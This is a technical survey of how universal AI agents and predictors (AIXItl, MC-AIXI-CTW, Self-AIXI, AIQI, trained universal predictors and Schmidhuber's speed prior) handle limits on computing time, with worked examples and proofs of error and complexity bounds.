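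Very short cycles, in which a candidate outputs "wait" while it works on the puzzle, would partly change this. A valid claim would have to allow for environments that count the waits, so the candidate's thinking time would become a modelled event. But AIXItl would still have to run up to 2<sup>*l*</sup> candidates within each short cycle. Either the environment must stand still during this search, or AIXItl must again have much faster hardware than its candidates are assumed to have. Orseau and Ring ask the further question of what would happen to AIXItl as a physical machine in the world.

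### Hutter's reservations and his defence

One limitation Hutter lists is that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their actions with high claims of expected reward. A chess program that looks up excellent moves in a huge table, for instance, may be unable to calculate how much reward those moves will bring. Hutter doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, any program could find good actions without justifying them in some way. But he concedes that it may be impossible to turn this justification into an estimate of expected reward in a reasonable time.

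AIXItl also ignores any valid approximation that has no proof of its validity, or only a proof longer than *L*, however well the program acts. A larger *L* would admit some of these programs, but each bit added to *L* more than doubles the setup time.

Another difficulty is that the winning program may change from cycle to cycle, so a program has to be able to continue what another has begun. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, which is usually very hard even for a good player. A program may also steer the environment into situations where only it does well. He expects little trouble if life consists of independent episodes, because a better player can take over when a game ends.

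He defends the computing time mainly by arguing that the overhead is a constant. If some program outperforms human intelligence within given limits, then AIXItl with those limits will too, in the same time "up to an (unfortunately very large) constant factor". He calls the factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> unreasonably large, but accepts it as a well-known drawback of methods that run all programs and choose among their outputs.

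The factor is constant in that it does not grow with the number of cycles or depend on which competitor AIXItl has to match. This is relevant to how computing time grows over a long life, but less so to how well the agent does. In an environment that waits, computing time has no effect on reward, so AIXItl would obtain the same reward even if the factor grew in every cycle. But if a door locks at tick 1,000, the agent has to answer within 1,000 ticks, and a constant factor of a million is enough to prevent that. Hutter himself warned in 2002 that notation which hides constants can be severely misleading, and pointed out that it treats even 10<sup>42</sup> as a constant.

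### The lever

Schmidhuber directs a similar objection at the setup. He imagines an environment in which the agent obtains the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. AIXItl receives nothing while it checks proofs, because it is not pressing the lever. A bound that ignores constants leaves out the setup time, but a utility function that adds up reward over the agent's whole life still reflects the lost reward. If each press took ten ticks and earned one unit, the agent would forgo about 10<sup>33</sup> units during a setup of 1.3 × 10<sup>34</sup> ticks. Schmidhuber observes that a few simple axioms about this environment would allow a short proof that it is better to interrupt the setup and start pressing.

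Hutter's formal model avoids this problem because the setup takes place before the first cycle and the environment does nothing until the first action, so no reward is lost. Schmidhuber himself describes the setup as an offline phase before the interaction begins. The lever example therefore assumes that the agent's life has already started and that time passes for both agent and environment. Schmidhuber builds this assumption into his own design, the Gödel machine, which counts the time spent searching for proofs as part of the machine's life.

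A designer could also reply that the setup does not depend on the task. Someone could run it once, store the surviving programs and install them in any number of agents, so none of them would have to leave a lever unpressed. This would answer the objection in principle, although the setup would still take longer than anyone could wait. It would not reduce the overhead in each cycle, so an agent at the door with the finished list would still need up to 839 million ticks.

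Hutter uses the setup phase in his discussion of code-breaking. No practical setup time is enough to factor the public number of an RSA code, but in theory a long enough setup allows AIXItl to find the factors once and for all, after which decryption is easy. For example, a surviving program could contain the two primes as constants. The part of the task that takes the most computation would then be complete before the first cycle, with no loss of reward.

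### A faster search for programs

AIXItl runs all its candidates to the end, including the useless ones. Hutter's algorithm of 2002 avoids most of this work for problems with an exact specification. It takes a description of a function, such as a slow program that computes it, and solves the problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably computes the same function. It does this by running three processes in parallel:

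- The first receives 10% of the computing time. It searches through all proofs for programs that provably compute the function, together with a provable bound on how long each of them takes.
- The second also receives 10%. It calculates these time bounds for the given input and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
- The third receives 80% and runs that program. It starts with one step, then two, then four, and so on, and switches to a better program whenever the second process has found one.

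For any provably correct program *p* with a provable time bound *t*<sub>*p*</sub>, the running time on an input *x* is at most

$$5\cdot t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

The middle term is proportional to the time needed to calculate the bound, which is often short. Neither *d*<sub>*p*</sub> nor *c*<sub>*p*</sub> depends on the input. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two *n* × *n* matrices. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a known but more complicated one takes a multiple of *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. If an undiscovered method needed only a multiple of *n*² log *n*, and this were provable in principle, the algorithm would be at most about five times slower than that method on sufficiently large matrices, even without being told that the method exists.

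Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, suggests using this algorithm to remove AIXItl's factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup>, and reports that the factor of 5 can be reduced to 1 + ε for any small ε. However, the algorithm adds a constant that is even larger than the factor it replaces. In the 2002 version, *c*<sub>*p*</sub> is of order 40 · 2<sup>*L*+1</sup> · *L*², where *L* is now the length of the proof about *p*. For a 100-bit proof, this is about 10<sup>36</sup> ticks.

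Even the small factor matters in the door example. If the fastest provably correct program answers at tick 800, a factor of 5 delays the answer to tick 4,000. A factor of 1.25 or less would deliver it by tick 1,000, when the door locks, but only if the proof search had already finished. Hutter notes that when the algorithm has to solve the same problem for many inputs, the proof search can resume where it stopped, so the large constant arises only once. An agent with many doors to open could benefit from this if missing the first ones is acceptable.

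AIXItl's proofs concern only claims of reward, and a timer enforces its time limit. This algorithm instead uses proofs about running time to choose the faster of two programs that compute the same function. But its input stays the same while it works. Hutter also describes a version for continuous streams of input and output, which requests each new input symbol when it is ready, so the source of the input waits, as the environment does in AIXI's protocol.

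### Variants without a time limit

Susumu Katayama makes AIXI computable without timers in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*. He writes the environment programs in a restricted language in which every program halts. There are still infinitely many programs, so the agent calculates the value of each action digit by digit and runs longer programs only when the shorter ones aren't enough to decide between actions. For example, if going left is ahead after the agent has run the programs of up to 12 bits, and all longer programs together have too little weight to change that, the agent can go left without running any of them.

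Two actions with exactly the same value would keep this calculation going forever. Katayama therefore subtracts a tiny random amount from the prior weight of each program, so that exact ties have probability zero. He proves that the resulting agent, UCAI, finishes its calculation with probability 1. This result concerns computability and sets no limit on how many ticks a cycle takes. Katayama also notes that the time saved by skipping longer programs is unpredictable.

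AIXItl limits the length and computing time of its agent programs. Those programs' claims refer to the full universal prior, which includes environments of any length and speed. Katayama mistakenly says that AIXItl limits the environment programs, and concludes that UCAI covers more environments. His description fits the time-limited prior that Hutter rejected, so UCAI is more general than that design, but his argument does not establish that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl.

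Katayama says that when an agent interacts with the real world, its processing time for each cycle should be considered limited. If a deadline arrives before the agent finishes calculating, it can choose at random among the actions that are best according to the digits it has so far. He argues that this uses time better than setting a separate timer for each environment program, because the agent stops only when it has to.

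In the example of the door that locks at tick 500, UCAI could therefore act on whatever it has worked out so far if someone interrupts it in time. The interruption has to come from outside the theory because UCAI, like AIXItl, cannot work out that it should stop calculating before the door locks.

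## Fixed simulation budgets in MC-AIXI-CTW and later approximations

AIXItl's setup takes too long to be practical. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. The agent keeps the structure of AIXI's formula but replaces both of its parts. It predicts percepts with context tree weighting, a method from data compression, rather than by running all environment programs, and it samples possible courses of events rather than evaluating every one. More samples generally lead to better decisions, so the designer has to choose how many the agent draws before each action.

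### Learning with context trees

The agent writes its whole history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept one bit at a time. It counts how often zeros and ones have followed the same recent bits, called the context. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a context, the probability that the next bit is a one is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). After one zero and three ones, for example, this is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

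The difficulty is choosing how many past bits to use as context. Long contexts capture more structure, but each occurs rarely, so the counts stay small. A prediction suffix tree sets the context length case by case. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit is a 1, and the last two bits if it is a 0. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all such trees up to a depth of *D* bits and gives simpler trees more weight. There are 5 trees up to depth 2, 26 up to depth 3 and 458,330 up to depth 5.

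The algorithm computes this average without visiting the trees one by one. It stores counts for every context of up to *D* bits and combines them, starting with the longest contexts:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P_n^{\text{counts}}+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here *P*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>counts</sup> is the probability of the bits seen so far in context *n*, computed from that context's counts alone. *P*<sub>*n*0</sub> and *P*<sub>*n*1</sub> are the combined probabilities for the two contexts that reach one bit further back. At every context, the formula gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking further back. A new bit affects only *D* + 1 contexts, so the work per bit grows linearly with *D* and does not increase as the agent runs longer.

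MC-AIXI-CTW is less general than AIXI because it considers a much smaller class of environments. Veness and colleagues proved that the agent's predictions converge quickly if the environment follows fixed rules and depends only on a limited stretch of recent history. They consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

### One decision, step by step

In Tiger, a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold lies behind the other. Opening the tiger's door costs 100 and finding the gold earns 10. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. A percept takes 9 bits, and the agent looks five cycles ahead. It chooses an action as follows:

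1. It starts a search tree whose root is the current history.
2. It picks an imagined action. It first tries every action once, and then favours actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
3. It draws an imagined percept from the context trees, bit by bit, and updates them as if the percept had really arrived.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a situation that is new to the search. From there, it picks actions at random until it has imagined five cycles in total.
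5. It adds up the imagined rewards, updates the average for every situation it passed through, and restores the context trees to their earlier state.
6. If it has completed fewer than *N* simulations, it returns to the root and starts again at step 2.
7. It outputs the action with the highest average, receives the real percept and updates the context trees.

In step 2, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

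$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}}$$

The first term is the average reward of the futures that began with *a*, divided by both the number of remaining cycles *m* and the range of possible rewards from *α* to *β*. In the second term, *T* is the number of simulations that have passed through this situation, and *T*<sub>*a*</sub> is the number in which the agent chose *a*. This term grows while the agent chooses other actions, so the search never permanently stops trying *a*. The constant *C* sets how much the search explores.

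The number of simulations, *N*, appears only in step 6. It is not in the history, so the context trees cannot learn about it. It is also absent from the simulated futures, where each action follows the previous percept with no search in between.

### Experiments in environments that wait

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on a computer with two four-core 2.53 GHz processors. The agent first learned each task while taking some random actions, using 500 simulations per search. They then switched off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table lists the settings that gave optimal or nearly optimal results.

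| Task | Context depth (bits) | Horizon (cycles) | Simulations | Search time per cycle | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 32 | 10 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 12 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 9 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
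| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Scores are not comparable across tasks because each task has its own rewards. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, even a perfect player in the agent's position earns only 1/18, or about 0.06, per round against this opponent. The two Tiger tasks need the longest searches. At 25,000 simulations of five cycles each, a single decision in Tiger requires simulating more than a million bits.

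All of these environments were turn-based, so their state did not change while the agent searched. In Extended Tiger, searching for 12.6 hours instead of 12.6 seconds would have left the game in the same state.

This also holds for the largest task, a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees very little of the maze. Each cycle, it receives 16 bits about nearby walls, food it can see or smell, visible ghosts, and whether a power pill is active. It loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and gains 10 for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze. The game has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. With a context depth of 96 bits, a horizon of four cycles and 500 simulations, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to hunt ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty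 corridors. Its score improved with experience and with more simulations.

Veness and colleagues give no search time for Pac-Man. The time a simulation takes grows with context depth, horizon and the number of bits in a percept, and a comparison with the cheese maze on this basis suggests about two thirds of a second per move. In the arcade game, the ghosts cover several squares in that time, but in this version they stood still until Pac-Man had moved.

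### What the budget guarantees

The search is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it can return an answer whenever it stops and the answer tends to improve with time. In the published pseudocode, the search continues "until out of time", while in the experiments the limit was a number of simulations. This budget is external because the agent does not choose the number or predict its effects.

The time needed for a fixed number of simulations varies between games. According to the table, a simulation took about 0.4 milliseconds in Kuhn poker and 1.6 in tic-tac-toe, so 500 simulations would take 0.2 seconds in Kuhn poker and 0.8 in tic-tac-toe. A time limit would keep the delay constant and let the number of simulations vary.

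As the number of simulations *N* goes to infinity, the search's estimated values are guaranteed to converge to the true values under the model used for the search, and the probability of choosing a worse action approaches zero. This guarantee holds for a fixed horizon. In Extended Tiger, for example, the agent sits on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door. Listening can therefore improve the agent's reward in the third cycle at the earliest, and a search with a horizon of two cycles would not reveal this benefit however many simulations it ran.

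The guarantee also doesn't establish how good the action is after one second, since an agent that discarded its first billion simulations would still satisfy it. Only experiments can show how much a given number of simulations achieves. Veness and colleagues compared their tree search with a simpler planner that tries each first action equally often and then follows random actions, giving both the same number of simulations. In Extended Tiger, the tree search averaged a reward of 3.97 per cycle and the simpler planner averaged −0.97. In most of the other tasks, the two planners' results were almost the same.

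Veness and colleagues argue that the complete agent's average reward approaches the optimum in environments that follow fixed rules, have limited memory and allow recovery from every mistake. They concede that the argument isn't completely rigorous. They measure experience in cycles, as in the results for AIXI.

### The door with a fixed number of simulations

Suppose the agent uses its simulations to work on the puzzle at the door, and each one takes 2 ticks. After *N* simulations, its answer is right with probability

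$$\min\left(1,\;0.2+\frac{N}{500}\right)$$

With *N* = 500, the agent answers at tick 1,000, so it always succeeds if the door locks at that tick and always fails if the door locks at tick 500. With *N* = 250, it answers at tick 500 and has a 0.7 chance of success at either door. If the designer then doubles the horizon, each simulation takes about twice as long, so the 250 simulations end at about tick 1,000 and the agent misses the early lock. Stopping the search at tick 500 instead of after 250 simulations would prevent this, but the designer would still have to know the deadline.

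The agent can't correct a bad setting by learning. If it meets the early-locking door repeatedly with *N* = 500, all its answers come too late, and the context trees come to predict no reward for answering. That prediction is accurate for an agent with this delay. But the agent can't discover that a quicker answer would have opened the door, because searching less is not among its actions. Adding a clock to its observations would let it learn that late answers fail, but it would still run all 500 simulations. To learn how long to search, an agent needs a different design that treats stopping as a choice.

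A constant delay is at least something the agent can learn. In a Pac-Man game that never paused, the context trees could learn where the ghosts tend to be when a move takes effect, as long as the delay stayed about the same. If the designer changed *N*, the environment would seem different to the agent, which would have to relearn part of it.

### Searching less, or not at all

Context tree weighting and this kind of tree search remain the standard way to approximate AIXI. The 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues presents both, with algorithms readers can implement. Designs since MC-AIXI-CTW have mostly enlarged the model class or reduced the search.

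*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) presents an agent that describes its history by logical statements, such as whether the infection rate in some group is above a certain level, instead of by its most recent bits. The agent selects a small set of useful statements, so many different histories count as the same state. It can then store its value estimates for its whole life and reuse them in later cycles, which greatly reduces the number of simulations it needs per decision.

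Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people linked by 5,451 contacts. In each cycle it could vaccinate or quarantine a group, or do nothing. When vaccines were weak, it learned to quarantine almost all the time. When they were strong, it relied mainly on vaccination, but it kept vaccinating people who could gain no further immunity, despite the penalty for doing so. The epidemic advanced only after each action, which is a reasonable approximation if a cycle stands for a day, since a few seconds of search would hardly matter in a real epidemic. But the logical statements concern only past actions and percepts, so the agent can't use them to represent how long it searches.

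Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the search for the best plan. It learns one model of its environment and another of its own behaviour. For each possible action, it predicts what it would do afterwards and how much reward would follow, then chooses the action with the highest predicted value. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes this as a way to approximate AIXI by learning instead of exhaustive search. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares it to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

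Self-AIXI models itself as a policy, so its self-model predicts the agent's next action but not how long the agent takes to compute it. In its universal form, Self-AIXI also has no limit on computation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* points out that the original proofs assume the agent's own policy is among those it considers possible, but do not construct a class of policies for which this is true.

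*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the environment model as well. Its agent, AIQI, predicts directly from its history how much reward will follow each action. It usually picks the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally picks at random. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour, if the true distribution of its own future rewards is among the hypotheses it considers. They also used their method to repair the optimality proof for a version of Self-AIXI that takes some random actions. Both results concern the limit of infinitely many cycles.

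Kim and Lee also built a computable version of AIQI with context tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW by wall-clock time. AIQI did better within the available time on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. These results are evidence about performance per second, which the limit theorems don't cover. But Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 200, 200 and 40 simulations per decision on these tasks, whereas Veness and colleagues had needed 5,000, 250 and 500 for nearly optimal play. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

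The games in this comparison still paused while either agent computed. AIQI's speed helped because it could complete more cycles and gain more experience in the same time. In a game that continued during computation, AIQI would also have acted on more recent observations. It has no search to cut short, and its computation per action depends on settings such as context depth and the number of reward levels it distinguishes. As with *N*, the designer chooses these settings, and they do not appear in the agent's history.

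### Predictors trained on programs with a step limit

Another line of work moves most of the computation into training. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine and trained neural networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. With unlimited programs, this data would follow the universal prior of Solomonoff's theory. Since some programs never stop, they used a version with three limits:

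$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{\substack{p:\;\ell(p)\le L\\ U^s(p)=x*}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers all programs *p* of at most *L* bits whose output begins with *x* when the machine *U* runs them for *s* steps. Outputs have at most *n* symbols. As all three limits grow, the sum approaches the universal prior.

In the experiments, each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and produced at most 256 symbols. A program that produces all 256 therefore averages fewer than four steps per symbol. If a program prints one symbol immediately and needs 1,001 steps for the next, the second never appears in the training data, however short the program is.

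This limit applies to the programs that generate the data, much like the time-limited prior that Hutter rejected for agents. The network's number of layers separately limits how much sequential computation it can do for each symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a straightforward imitation of an *s*-step program would need *s* layers, though networks can learn shortcuts. Letting a network write out intermediate reasoning would give it more sequential computation.

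The network can't observe either limit. Its input contains the symbols but not the number of steps that produced them. When a program's output is short, the training score excludes the empty positions after it, so the network does not learn to predict where an output stops. The step limit affects its predictions only by keeping some sequences out of the training data.

Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better. In a separate test, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on data for which context tree weighting is the optimal predictor, and the largest transformer matched it. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did poorly on sequences of 1,024. These networks only predict, so an agent that used one in place of context trees would still need a planner with its own limit on computation.

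A predictor with a 1,000-step limit need not be optimal, even though the approximation converges to the universal prior as the limits grow. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites Tom Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's theory. It also describes an ideal learner that would hold beliefs about which universal machine generated the data, but this learner is uncomputable too. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines the robustness of the trained predictors.

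## The speed prior: a price on the environment's computation

The 1,000-step limit in Grau-Moya and colleagues' training data is a sharp cutoff. A prior can instead lower a program's weight gradually as its running time grows. Schmidhuber proposed such a prior in 2000, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, and later devoted a paper to it, *The Speed Prior* (2002). The penalty applies to the programs that might be generating the data, not to the agent predicting that data.

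### Why slow data should be improbable

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs. Schmidhuber finds this implausible if something actually has to run the program. He imagines a "Great Programmer" with large but limited resources who computes our universe, perhaps as a by-product of searching for something else. The more resources a computation needs, the less likely such a programmer is to carry it out.

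The Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior* uses the more familiar example of a personal computer, where most of the data generated take microseconds to compute, some take seconds, a few files take hours and very few take days. This makes it plausible that probability falls as computing time rises, but it doesn't determine how fast.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, postulates that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within *t* steps is at most inversely proportional to *t*. Doubling *t* therefore halves the upper limit on this probability.

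The argument assumes that a deterministic program computes the data. Solomonoff's theory assumes only that the data's probabilities are computable, so it also allows for a truly random source. If the speed prior describes our universe, apparent randomness must come from a fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random. Schmidhuber therefore predicts a hidden pattern in the decay of neutrons. He also predicts that large-scale quantum computation will not work well, because it would require too many resources.

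### FAST, phase by phase

To turn the postulate into a prior, Schmidhuber needed an efficient way to compute everything. His procedure, FAST, adapts a search method by Leonid Levin and works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program *p* of at most *i* bits for 2<sup>*i*−ℓ(*p*)</sup> steps, starting from the beginning each time, and writes down the output. In phase 3, for example, programs of one bit get four steps, programs of two bits get two, and programs of three bits get one. Phase 4 doubles all these times and adds the four-bit programs, which get one step each.

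Restarting every program in each phase wastes little time, because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. Once a program is included, FAST spends a fixed share of each phase on it, about one millionth for a 20-bit program. FAST therefore produces every output as quickly as the fastest program for it, up to a constant factor that may be very large.

The phase in which a string *x* first appears depends on its Levin complexity:

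$$Kt(x)=\min_p\,[\,\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\,]$$

Here *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps *p* needs to output *x*. Adding one bit to the program counts as much as doubling its running time. The string *x* first appears in phase *Kt*(*x*), rounded up to a whole number.

Since each phase costs about twice as much as the last, Schmidhuber makes it half as probable. Within a phase, he weights programs by length, as in the universal prior:

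$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The inner sum covers the programs that output *x* in phase *i*. One could also sample from this prior by tossing a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes *i* tosses, allowing 2<sup>*i*</sup> steps. One then runs a program whose bits also come from coin tosses, halving the allowance whenever the program requests another bit. *S*(*x*) is the probability that the output begins with *x*.

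### A variant, and an example

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a more direct definition, which divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

This variant also satisfies the postulate. If no program can output a string within *t* steps, every program that outputs it has a weight below 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>/*t*. Filan and colleagues add up these weights over all such strings, counting only the shortest when one string is the beginning of another. The terms 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup> then sum to at most 1, so the total is at most 1/*t*.

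Filan and colleagues also showed that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives each program the weight 2<sup>−2ℓ(*p*)</sup>/*t*(*p*, *x*). Length counts twice because a longer program first finishes in a later, less probable phase and has a lower weight within that phase.

Suppose two programs output the same data. Program A is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, while program B is 15 bits long and takes a million.

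| | Universal prior | Variant | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 2<sup>−20</sup>/1,000 | 2<sup>−49</sup> |
| Weight of B | 2<sup>−15</sup> | 2<sup>−15</sup>/1,000,000 | 2<sup>−49</sup> |
| Odds | 32 to 1 for B | 31 to 1 for A | Equal |

The last column follows from the phases. Program A first finishes in phase 30, where 20-bit programs get 1,024 steps. Program B first finishes in phase 35, where 15-bit programs get 1,048,576. Each also finishes in every later phase. Phases from 30 onwards have a total probability of 2<sup>−29</sup>, and those from 35 onwards have 2<sup>−34</sup>. Multiplying the first total by 2<sup>−20</sup> for A and the second by 2<sup>−15</sup> for B gives 2<sup>−49</sup> in both cases. The match is exact only because phases round running times up to powers of two; the approximate formula puts B about 2% higher.

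The odds can change even while both programs still fit the data. Suppose the data become ten times as long, and A's running time grows in proportion to the length while B's grows with its square. A then needs 10,000 steps and B needs 100 million, so the variant's odds for A rise from 31 to about 312. Under both speed priors, programs whose running time grows faster than the fastest program's eventually have almost no influence, whereas under the universal prior a program loses weight only by contradicting the data.

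### How many errors the predictor makes

A prior becomes a predictor if one always guesses the next bit with the greater weight. When such a guess is wrong, the correct bit had at most half of the available weight, so every error at least halves the weight of the data seen so far. But if a program *p* generates the data, their weight under the variant never falls below 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>/*t*. After *n* bits, which take *p* a total of *t*(*n*) steps, the number of errors is therefore at most

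$$\ell(p)+\log_2 t(n)$$

The predictor makes at most 30 errors if A generates the data in the example, and at most 35 if B does. With the universal prior, the limits are 20 and 15, whatever the running times. Penalizing time thus adds only a logarithmic number of errors. If the first *n* bits take *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, it adds about 60 to the limit after a million bits.

Filan and colleagues proved a more general result for random data. It requires that some algorithm can estimate the probability of any string up to a constant factor in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. Even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes some errors on random data. If it makes *L* errors on average, the variant makes at most

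$$2D+2\sqrt{L\,D}$$

more, where *D* grows only logarithmically with the length of the data. Suppose that *D* is 100 after a million bits and the informed predictor has made 100,000 errors. The variant then makes at most about 6,500 more. As the data grow, the additional errors per bit approach zero.

For data from a deterministic program that runs in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior also makes only logarithmically many errors. For random data, the proof fails because description length counts twice. A typical record of *n* coin tosses has no description much shorter than *n* bits, so its guaranteed weight is only about 2<sup>−2*n*</sup> instead of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. The resulting bound grows in proportion to *n*, which makes it too weak to be useful. Filan and colleagues suspect that the variant's result does not carry over to Schmidhuber's prior, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement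 Learning* (2016) also calls the question open.

### What it costs to compute a speed prior

Both speed priors can be computed to any desired relative accuracy by running FAST until the remaining phases can no longer change the result much. For Schmidhuber's prior, the phases after the first *k* add at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup> in total. Every string of *n* bits has a program that spells it out, so its weight is at least about 2<sup>−2*n*</sup>, and about 2*n* phases are enough. The computing time is exponential in *n*.

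The variant is harder to compute because long programs that run quickly matter more. The programs that FAST has not reached after *k* phases may still add about 2/*k*, so the number of phases has to grow exponentially, which makes the computing time doubly exponential. Ignoring smaller factors, Filan and colleagues' methods need about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) steps for a 10-bit string under Schmidhuber's prior, and more than 2<sup>1000</sup> under the variant. The variant has the better guarantee for random data but takes far more computation, at least with these methods.

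Prediction time also depends on the data. If a program generates a sequence in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior can predict it in polynomial time too, but the polynomial has a higher degree. Suppose the first *n* symbols take *n*<sup>2</sup> steps to generate. The proven upper bound on the time to predict the next symbol is of order *n*<sup>6</sup> log *n*. For a thousand symbols, generating them takes a million steps, while the bound for prediction is more than 10<sup>18</sup>. For the variant, Filan and colleagues could guarantee only exponential time on such sequences.

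*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) examines a restricted speed prior, which includes only programs as long as the string itself. For a string of *n* bits, a conventional computer checks 2<sup>*n*</sup> programs. A quantum counting algorithm would reduce this to about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> operations. For 60 bits, that is about a billion instead of a billion billion. The number of operations still grows exponentially, and the paper conjectures that the problem is too hard for a quantum computer to do much better. If Schmidhuber's prediction about quantum computers is correct, even this speedup will not be available on a large scale.

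### A sequence that always contradicts the predictor

Filan and colleagues proved that no good approximation of either speed prior runs in polynomial time. To prove this, they assume that such an approximation exists and use it to construct a sequence that it always predicts wrongly.

Suppose a program approximates the variant to within 10% and needs at most *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for a string of *n* bits. The contradiction arises as follows:

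1. Start with an empty sequence. At every position, use the approximation to calculate the weights of both possible next bits, and append the bit with the lower weight. If they are tied, append 1, and let the predictor guess 0.
2. Generating *n* bits this way takes 2*n* approximations, or at most about 2*n*<sup>4</sup> steps. The sequence is therefore computable in polynomial time. Suppose its program is 1,000 bits long.
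3. The bound on errors applies to this sequence. With a 10% inaccuracy, each error still reduces the weight of the data to at most 55% of what it was. After 10,000 bits, the predictor can have made at most about 1,220 errors.
4. But the sequence contradicts every guess, so the predictor has made 10,000.

Therefore, no such approximation can exist. Replacing *n*<sup>3</sup> with another power changes only the logarithmic term, and a long enough sequence still leads to a contradiction. A similar argument works for Schmidhuber's prior.

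The same arithmetic gives a lower bound on the predictor's running time. The predictor errs on all *n* bits of its contradicting sequence, so the bound on errors must be at least *n*. For a program of ℓ bits and a 10% inaccuracy, this requires at least about 2<sup>0.86*n*−ℓ</sup> steps, so the worst-case computing time is exponential. Schmidhuber's prior can still predict each polynomial-time sequence in polynomial time, because the required power depends on the sequence and no single power is enough for all of them.

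The predictor's guarantee thus covers all processes that run in polynomial time, but the predictor itself does not run in polynomial time. Similarly, the universal prior predicts all computable sequences but is not computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning. In its general form, the argument shows that no computable predictor can eventually predict every computable sequence correctly.

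A predictor can run in polynomial time if its guarantee covers fewer sources. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk constructed one for sources that stay within a time limit the designer chooses in advance, such as *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. With that limit, it may fail on a source that needs *n*<sup>4</sup> steps. The variant needs no preset limit, but takes much longer to compute.

According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), prediction would be efficient for all sources with a given time limit if a fast randomized algorithm could distinguish strings that have a short, fast program from strings that have no short program at all. The prediction time would then be polynomial in the source's time limit and other parameters. But such an algorithm would also break cryptographic generators, whose outputs have short, fast programs but should look like strings that have no short program.

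### Whose computing time counts

In both speed priors, *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps a hypothetical program *p* takes to generate the data *x*. The formula does not include the time the predictor's machine spends evaluating all these programs. The bound on errors does not include it either, because the next symbol arrives only after the predictor has guessed.

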